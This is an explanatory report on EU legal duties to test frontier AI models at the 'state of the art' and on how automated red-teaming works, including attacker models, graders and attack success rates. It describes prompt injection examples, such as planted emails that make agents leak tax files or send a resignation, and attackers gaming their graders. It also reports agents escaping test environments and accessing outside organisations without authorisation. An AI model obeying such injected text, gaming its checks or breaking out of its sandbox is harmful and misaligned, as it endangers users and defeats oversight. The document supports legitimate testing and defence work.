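# Automated red-teaming and model-graded scoring under state-of-the-art duties

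## The legal scale of technical maturity and the duty to test AI models

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. At first, specialists in weapons, fraud or computer security did this by hand, typing requests into a model and reading its answers. Developers now automate much of this work. In automated red-teaming, an AI system called the attacker model writes attacks on the model being tested (the target model), tries them out and improves them. Another AI system, the model grader, scores each of the target's answers as harmful or harmless.

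Some laws oblige developers to test their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art". Suppose a company is about to release a new model in the European Union. The company runs an attacker model against it over a weekend, a grader scores 200,000 answers and flags 40 as harmful, and the company sends the result to the regulator. An official there has to decide whether this testing was enough. She could find out whether other developers test in the same way, or whether anyone has checked that the attacker finds the attacks that matter and that the grader recognises harm. The answers may well differ, and which one counts depends on what "state of the art" means.

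"State of the art" means roughly "the newest" in everyday English, but in technology law it marks one level on a scale of technical maturity. The best-known version of that scale comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor.

### The three levels of the Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a licence required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set a more concrete standard and referred the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) on 8 August 1978.

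The judges upheld the statute. They reasoned that a fixed safety rule would hold back both technical progress and protection, while an open term adapts to new developments. But agencies and courts then have to work out what the term requires each time. The judges also described three open terms that a legislature can choose from, and lawyers and engineers have used them as a three-level scale ever since. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German commission that looks after workplace safety in standard-setting, sets out the modern version of the scale.

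The lowest level, the generally recognised rules of technology, covers solutions that people have tried in practice and that most practitioners accept. This level is easy to apply because, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted, an agency need only find out the majority opinion among practising technicians. But most practitioners take time to accept new solutions, so the standard lags behind what the best engineers can already do.

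The state of the art is the middle level. According to the judges, it requires neither general recognition nor practical confirmation, which removes the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. The positive test comes from German statutes. The Bavarian environment agency reprints the definition from Germany's main law on industrial pollution (Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt, *Stand der Technik nach §3 Abs. 6 BImSchG*, 2019). Roughly translated, the state of the art is the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which the practical suitability of a measure appears assured for a stated purpose, such as limiting emissions or keeping a plant safe.

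On the face of it, the court and the statute disagree about practice. They fit together if "practical confirmation" means a long record in ordinary use. The statutory wording is that suitability must *appear assured*, and good results at one or two comparable plants could be enough for that. An annex to the same law, which the agency reproduces in *Kriterien zur Bestimmung des Standes der Technik* (2019), points the same way. It lists thirteen criteria for deciding what the state of the art is. One of them is whether operators have successfully tried comparable methods in operation, and another is progress in scientific knowledge. (The annex also lets the effort be weighed against the benefit, so cost has a place at this level.)

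The state of science and technology is the highest level, and parliament chose it for nuclear plants. At this level, a precaution can be necessary even if most engineers have not accepted it and no plant uses it. The Federal Constitutional Court tied the level to "the best possible protection against dangers and risks", which depends on what current knowledge shows to be necessary as well as on what industry can build. KAN's summary of the level as what is technically feasible at present is therefore probably too narrow. The court did not demand zero risk, but it held that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be.

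### How a method moves through the levels

Suppose that inspectors everywhere use X-ray film to look for cracks in the welds of steam boilers. A university group then builds an ultrasonic scanner that, on test pieces with cracks of known size, finds fine cracks that the film misses. No boiler operator owns such a scanner, but it still matters under a duty set at the state of science and technology, because engineers now know that film misses dangerous cracks.

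Three years later, two power stations have scanned their boilers during shutdowns, cut out the suspicious welds and found cracks where the scanner had shown them. The scanner is now state of the art, though nine inspectors in ten still use film. An operator who sticks to film still follows the generally recognised rules but would struggle to meet a state-of-the-art duty. After another ten years, most inspectors own a scanner, every training course teaches it, and using it has become a generally recognised rule. The device has hardly changed over this period, but the evidence for it and the number of people who rely on it have grown.

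| Level | Acceptance it requires | Proof it requires | The scanner gets there when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Most practitioners | A record in practice | Most inspectors use it |
| State of the art | No majority | Practical suitability appears assured | Two power stations have checked its results |
| State of science and technology | None | Current scientific knowledge | The laboratory results are in |

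The scale combines how widely practitioners accept a method with how well it has been proved. In the boiler story the two rise together because the inspectors waited for evidence before they bought. But a profession can adopt a tool because it is convenient or because competitors have it, and never measure how often it is wrong, while a careful trial can prove a method that hardly anyone then uses.

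According to KAN, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that a German industrial standard may reflect accepted good practice or lag behind it. A 1987 judgment allowed critical scrutiny of standards, and KAN adds that this applies above all to new standards not yet proven in practice.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 to amend the EU's AI Act, distinguishes more clearly between following leading practice and showing that it works. Among other things, it prohibits certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under recital 12, a provider's safeguards count as adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider that follows leading practice must therefore also demonstrate that its safeguards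 have this effect. The recital does not concern the duty to test models, and recitals only guide interpretation, but EU legislators can evidently ask for proof of effectiveness in addition to the state of the art when they want it.

The distinction matters in practice to the official reviewing the weekend test. If every large developer used model graders but none had measured the graders' errors, the method would be widely accepted but largely unproven.

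### The testing duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. In short, a systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, for instance through harm to public health or safety.

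Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory, and so is documenting it. The paragraph does not specify whether human experts must take part or whether automated testing is enough. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" modifies "protocols and tools", and attacker models and model graders are tools in any ordinary sense. The standard thus applies to them directly, as well as to the testing programme as a whole.

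The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" are in tension. A standard takes time and agreement, so it tends to reflect what is generally accepted, while the state of the art can be well ahead of what the majority accepts. Standards bodies have dealt with this problem for decades. KAN holds that a standard must match the state of the art at least on the day it is published, after which the two diverge. Methods of attacking AI models change quickly, so a standard for testing them could fall behind soon after publication.

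The Act does not define "state of the art". Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that it also lacks any procedure for deciding which measures qualify or for settling competing claims. The German scale cannot fill the gap by itself, since EU courts normally interpret the terms of EU law independently of national law. This section uses the scale as a yardstick, but it is not binding under the Act.

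An older EU reading, however, is close to the German middle level. KAN reports that under the guide to the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines, a technical solution corresponds to the state of the art if it uses the most effective means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. Manufacturers need not adopt solutions still in development. On this reading, the ultrasonic scanner would not be required until operators could buy one.

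The duty applies only to the few companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a threshold the European Commission is reviewing. A hospital that only buys access to a chatbot has no duty under Article 55. Neither does a start-up with its own small model, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk for another reason.

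### The Code's definition

On 10 July 2025, a group of independent experts published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") explains how a provider can meet Article 55. The Code's glossary, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the processes and methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and mitigating those risks at a given time.

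The Code's scale resembles the German one, with best practice in place of the generally recognised rules. However, the German scheme relies on acceptance by the practitioners of a whole trade, while the Code relies on acceptance by the providers, a small number of companies that are themselves bound by the duty.

The German scale and the Code differ more in how they treat proof. The German middle level depends on practical suitability, which has no counterpart in the Code's definition. A method from a research paper published last month could stand at the forefront of relevant research even if nobody had used it on a commercial model. The scanner would arguably have qualified while it was still in the university laboratory. The Code's state of the art therefore extends up into the level that German law calls the state of science and technology. The Code deals with proof separately, through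 requirements on the scientific rigour of evaluations.

Taken literally, the words "goes beyond best practice" also have an odd consequence. On the German scale, a method can be both generally recognised and state of the art, as long as nothing better has come along. Under the Code, a method that all providers had accepted as the best would no longer go beyond best practice, so its success would cost it its state-of-the-art status. The drafters can hardly have meant that, and one of the recitals supports a more sensible reading by calling for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating risk. Even on that reading, if the company with the weekend test argues that all its competitors test the same way, it has only shown evidence of best practice, which the Code ranks below the state of the art.

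Many of the Code's provisions call for "appropriate" measures, a word that covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative techniques beyond it. Samwald and colleagues add in a recital that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A crude test may be enough for a model that is plainly incapable of the harm in question. For model evaluations, however, the Code expressly sets the state of the art as the minimum at several points.

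Eder and colleagues propose a way for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to tell whether a method is at the forefront. They argue that because the state of the art lies beyond what providers accept, the wider community of experts must validate it instead of the providers. They would apply three criteria: a measure must be technically feasible, it must strike a reasonable balance between effectiveness and burden, and independent people must be able to check the claims made for it. The Future Society, in its summary *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), mentions peer review and independent reproduction as ways to check these claims, and recommends that the AI Office keep a register of measures that currently qualify.

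The third criterion would restore proof to the definition and bring the Code much closer to the German middle level. The proposal has some standing because Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote it, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code, but it is still a proposal. The glossary entry mentions a forefront but not validation, so a provider could accept the memo's policy argument and still deny that the Code requires what the memo recommends.

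### What signing the Code does

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can show that they meet the Act by adhering to the Code, which also gives them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

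Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own statement of objectives, so signing it gives providers no safe harbour. A harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, would give them more protection. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that complies with one is presumed to conform to the obligations that the standard covers, and providers may rely on codes of practice only until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

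CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Signatories have therefore accepted a demanding definition of the state of the art. A company that did not sign is bound only by the undefined phrase in the Act, and it could argue for a milder standard, similar to the machinery guide's. The Commission might not accept that argument, since its officials would have the Code to compare it with.

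### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the enforcement powers and their legal bases. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93. In serious cases it can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

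Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The official with the weekend test would therefore probably start by asking the company how it had checked its grader.

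On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman publicly reminded providers that the Commission can recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

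In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had asked providers about security, how they monitor the use of their models, and external evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, names the two recipients in its title. The requests followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. Constantin notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

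## How AI attackers and model graders work

The weekend test combines an attacker model, a target model and a grader, a setup that goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote half a million questions to start conversations. The chatbot replied to each, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

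Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to handwritten tests and did not expect it to find every serious failure. The half-million questions were independent of one another, so the attacker could not adjust its approach after a harmless reply. Most current systems show the attacker the target's response and have it try again.

### One test from goal to score

An AI assistant that reads and answers a user's email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in text the assistant will read and the assistant obeys it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an email that tricks an assistant into forwarding the user's tax documents to a stranger. A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to get around the model's refusal to help with something harmful.

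A tester first turns this worry into a goal that can clearly succeed or fail, such as getting a tax document sent from a simulated mailbox to an outside address. She then sets the threat model, which defines what the attacker may see and change. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the threat model for OpenAI's current attacker model. GPT-Red can change one piece of text that the target will read, such as a search result, or a small set of unprotected files, but not protected files such as the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and can try its attacks on the target a limited number of times. In the email test, the attacker would control the body of one incoming message. If it could also edit the mailbox software, it would succeed in ways that no real outsider could.

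The attacker writes a first message, and the testing software places it in the mailbox and runs the assistant. The assistant summarises the unread mail and leaves the tax documents alone. The grader finds no outgoing document and marks the attack as failed. The attacker receives the verdict and a record of what the assistant did. If the assistant read the planted instruction and dismissed it as untrusted, the next version needs to make the instruction look more legitimate. If the assistant never opened the message, the subject line was probably at fault.

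The attacker that OpenAI built for its browser agent repeats this loop several times before committing to a final attack. It also reads the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. An in-house test can therefore be harsher than anything most real adversaries could manage, and an external tester without the same access has to use a weaker version of the loop.

The software then discards the trial runs, and a mixture of code and language models checks whether GPT-Red's final attack is valid. They reject any attack that breaks the threat model, for instance because it does not fit the format of the text it replaces, and a rejected attack earns nothing. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it at the agreed place and lets the target continue from there, and only the outcome of that run counts.

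### What drives the search

Test designs differ most in how they produce the next attempt. The simplest, replay, sends a stored list of known attacks or wraps each harmful request in stock disguises such as codes and role-play. Replay takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it works badly against the best current models. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made roughly 50,000 attempts of this kind against each of two frontier models and confirmed success in at most 0.2%. Nearly all the successes in its study came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal. A company that only replays old attacks can report a very low attack success rate for a model that an adaptive attacker would break.

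A prompted attacker is a general language model given a goal, instructions and a record of what it has tried. Its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same, so whatever it learns lasts only as long as the record. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes one such system, ARES, which the British company Faculty built to test for biological risks. One component writes opening questions on a topic the tester chooses. A second plays a malicious user and continues the conversation for several turns, and a third scores the result. A fourth passes the highest-scoring conversations back to the question writer, so that the next batch explores similar ground.

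It is unclear how much revision a good test needs. Wallace and colleagues gave a prompted attacker a fixed number of queries and compared using them on separate attempts with using them to revise one attack repeatedly. Revision broke the target in more scenarios, by the widest margin when the attacker had many queries. But AI4I found that attackers usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions and gained little from further ones. The two teams set different tasks, which may explain the difference. A tester who stops after two revisions should at least show that a longer search on the same task finds nothing more.

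Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. The attacker is rewarded according to how well each of its many attempts does, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of attack that earned a reward more likely. What it learns carries over to new tests. OpenAI chose this method because the attacks it was looking for can lead a target through tens or hundreds of steps, with success visible only at the end. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The designs can also be combined. GPT-Red, for example, is a trained attacker that revises its attacks within each test.

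### Why a reward for success alone produces repetitive attacks

When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, the share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to over 40%. Most of the increase came from one weakness. The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible, and the attacker learned to exploit this, so 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

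If only success earns a reward, an attacker's best strategy is to always use its most successful attack. For example, if three attacks succeed 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, always using the first earns an average reward of 0.90, and any mixture of the three earns less.

Training also pushes the attacker towards repetition one step at a time. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common training method in which the attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request. Each attack gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then weights each attack by its advantage,

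A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the 16 attacks and s is their standard deviation. If four attacks succeed, each of them has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful wordings more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four happen to be role-plays, the next batch will probably contain more role-plays, since nothing in the formula depends on how much the attacks resemble one another. And once all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so an attacker that has settled on one reliable trick has no incentive to leave it.

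Tava's earlier *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured the effect in three training runs. The median share of successful attacks rose from about 4% in the first few updates to 40% in the last few. The variety of attacks on the same request, measured as the average distance between embeddings (numerical representations that place similar texts close together), fell to about 62% of its starting level. In the follow-up study, Tava kept the target fixed in one run and retrained it to resist attacks in another. After 12 updates of the attacker, variety had fallen to 50% with the fixed target and to 89% with the retrained one. A company that tests a finished model before release has a fixed target, so it faces the larger drop. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from small open models with one run per condition.

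Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix the problem at OpenAI by rewarding variety. A language model first turned a collection of harmful requests into thousands of separate goals, each with its own question for the grader. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal in a row and could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, its reward included a diversity term:

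diversity = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt.

An exact repeat scored zero on this term. In one version, a further calculation removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that the term compared only the style of the attacks. The full reward multiplied success by diversity, so a repeat that succeeded and an original attack that failed both scored close to zero. The reward also penalised length, because the attacker had learned to raise its diversity score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

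The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The success rate is per attempt. A variety of 0 means the attacks were identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with an older "curiosity" reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
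| Trained on separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals and diversity reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals and style-only diversity reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Most of the gain in overall variety came from the separate goals, and the diversity reward added some more while modestly lowering the success rate. But the measure of variety is rough. The older curiosity method, which penalised resemblance to earlier batches, scored better on it than success-only training, yet its attacks seemed fairly uniform to human readers. The attackers also largely ignored their assigned goals and mostly learned to elicit anything that a general moderation model would flag. When Beutel and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its specific goal, the success rate of both attackers with a diversity reward dropped to 3%.

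Researchers have since looked for other ways to keep attacks varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety but made training unstable, causing some runs to collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) changes the objective so that the attacker learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. With the three attacks from the example above, it would use each about a third of the time. Wallace and colleagues report that early versions of OpenAI's attacker, which trained against a single model, often fell back on a narrow class of attacks. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different strengths, which forced it to look for each one's particular weakness.

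*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that succeeded against GPT-4o in 99.5% of cases, but it still reports trade-offs between covering many risks, varying the attacks and keeping them faithful to the intended harm. A high success rate on its own therefore does not show that a test was broad.

### How the grader decides

A program can check some outcomes without any judgement, such as whether a file left the mailbox, whether a secret number appears in a reply or whether a command ran. One of GPT-Red's goals against an AI-run vending machine was to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, and the price list shows whether that happened.

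Such checks can still give wrong results, because someone has to translate a rule into code. In one OpenAI test, the target had instructions to avoid emojis and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. The larger limitation is that simple programs can't detect many harms. They can't tell, for example, whether a page of chemistry advice would help a poisoner, so for most harmful text the tester needs a model grader or a person.

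The oldest type of model grader is a trained classifier. People label many examples as harmful or harmless, and a model learns from them to estimate the probability that a new answer is harmful. The tester then picks a threshold above which an answer counts as a failure (Beutel and colleagues used 0.5). A lower threshold misses fewer harmful answers but raises more false alarms. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they can have technical limits. The one Tava used accepts only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so the software may truncate a long answer before grading it.

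A general model prompted to act as a grader needs no labelled examples. The tester asks it a plain yes-or-no question. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write these questions, which makes it practical to test thousands of goals with a separate question for each. For a harmless practice goal, the question was whether the text urged daily exercise, and the score was the probability that the grader assigned to "yes". Hu and colleagues similarly use written safety policies instead of fixed examples of harmful content. However, the verdict depends on the question's wording and on what the general model knows about the subject.

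For specialised harms, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria with scores, and have a model apply it. The grader in ARES scores each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail, actionability and scale of harm, and cites the passages that support its scores. OpenAI's jailbreak rubrics measure how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible, which gives the attacker some reward for partial progress. Even with the experts' criteria, the model must be able to judge whether each answer meets them. Scoring a biology protocol for accuracy, for example, requires the ability to judge whether the protocol would work.

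A weak grader does more damage when it also trains the attacker. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, and fooling the grader may be easier than breaking the target. Beutel and colleagues called this an open problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports the same problem when the reward came from an off-the-shelf detector. The detector's measure did not quite match the attacker's goal, and the attacker gamed it more often. For this reason, OpenAI added two filters to its jailbreak tests. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or similar change, and the other rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation.

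### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario (one goal in one setting). The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

In the weekend test, the grader flagged 40 of 200,000 answers, or 0.02% of attempts. If the company ran 2,000 scenarios with 100 attempts each, the share of scenarios with at least one flag could range from 0.05%, if all 40 flags came from one scenario, to 2%, if each came from a different one.

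The rate per scenario also rises with persistence. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one had 392 attempts per request and the other had one. Their reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an older Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. A new attack method should therefore beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

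Scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

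Developers publish both kinds of rate, sometimes for the same attacker. For one experiment, Wallace and colleagues give the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, while OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), averages over all attempts on a different set of tests. For the newer Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an outside benchmark and 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If those 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true rate per scenario could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. A stronger attacker might also have succeeded in some of the same scenarios.

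### Benchmarks, expert tools and current practice

A fixed benchmark puts the same questions to every model, which makes results easy to compare, but it becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI reports that its latest models already score close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. Automated red-teaming generates new attacks for each model, so it can stay difficult for longer, but two models may then face different tests. The two methods overlap, since developers store successful attacks and reuse them later as a benchmark.

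People can also automate only part of red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods and says that the company uses all three. ARES is a mixed tool. An expert picks the topic, filters the conversations by score and can take over any of them at any point. In a trial with seven biology experts, participants generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand. However, some manual conversations ran to 50 messages, and Clarke reports that working by hand remained better for creative or highly contextual probing.

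OpenAI uses automated attacks in developing its models. When the attacker for its browser agent finds a new type of attack, the company trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the surrounding safeguards. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. A model trained against an attacker will look robust when the same attacker tests it, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also kept whole types of task, including software development, out of training. This makes the evaluation more informative, though most of it still uses attacks from one family of attackers.

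Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a more mixed programme of automated and human testing. An automated behavioural audit compares the model with its predecessors on matters such as cooperation with misuse and misleading users, and the card discusses the audit's potential blind spots. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic reports human-run and automated evaluations separately. It also uses outside testers. In a test of whether AI agents could run an influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

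Governments use these methods too. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The model eventually gave a full list of materials and instructions. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

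## Whether AI attackers find what human red-teamers find

The company with the weekend test used an attacker model and no human attackers, so the official needs to know how the two compare to judge what the company may have missed. OpenAI published the most lopsided comparison so far in July 2026. Its trained attacker, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, in 84% of a set of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. But in two earlier studies, people did better than AI attackers. The results differ partly because AI attackers have improved and partly because the studies count human success in very different ways.

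### GPT-Red and the prompt injection arena

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of target models train against each other at the same time. The targets earned a reward for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task, so once they learned to resist one trick, GPT-Red had to find another. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Attackers trained against fixed targets got better mainly at breaking those particular targets.

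The scenarios for the comparison came from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool made 271,588 prompt injection attempts on AI agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios. Each scenario fixed the harmful action in advance, and in most of them the agent also had to conceal the action from the user. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Of all the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

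OpenAI built a replica of this arena, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The two sides did not have equal resources. The human participants spread their effort over 13 models, whose names the organisers hid, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the competition. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. GPT-Red could concentrate on one model, test drafts on it many times before settling on a final attack, and write code to produce variations. Its testing tool could also return the probabilities the target had assigned to each word, whereas human participants saw the agent's response and, once they submitted an attack, the graders' scores.

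It is also unclear what the 13% measures. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI gives both figures as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe them as average attack success rates. Unless OpenAI's replica was much harder than the original competition, 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the participants broke as a group. From the competition's data, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario for a benchmark. Of the attacks they kept, 109 were on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%). The 13% is more likely the average success rate of individual human attacks when OpenAI reran them, and people may have written many of those attacks for other models.

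Even so, the counting method does not fully explain GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average with a single try per scenario and no access to the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. OpenAI also gave both models ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then made no further progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded at harder ones. So an AI attacker with a clear goal and free access to the target now beats the typical human entry at this kind of attack. A small team of experts with the same access and a week to work on GPT-5.1 would be harder to beat, but OpenAI did not test one.

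### The Crucible study

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, also found that automation succeeded more often than manual work. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public platform with 30 challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. The success rate, counted per user per challenge, was 69.5% when users automated at least some of the work and 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

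In this study, "automated" mostly means that people wrote scripts, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases the same person also attacked by hand. The study therefore provides little evidence about an AI system working alone, although the 160 purely automated cases had the highest success rate, at 76.9%.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers also classified sessions partly by volume, labelling those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They used a classifier and two language models for many of the unclear cases. Users decided for themselves whether to automate, and those who can program an attack may be better attackers anyway. Mulla and colleagues also point out that automation is biased toward harder challenges, because someone who cracks a challenge in five minutes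 has no reason to write a script. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible and sells this sort of testing.

Two of their examples illustrate the difference. In one challenge, a chatbot guarded a database table called "concessions". A script persisted through 613 failed variations, then got the contents by asking about "confessions". In another, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by disguising the request, telling the chatbot to make up a riddle about its secret string and write out only the answer. Successful manual attackers were also faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, though the same selection bias affects that figure.

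### Two comparisons that people won

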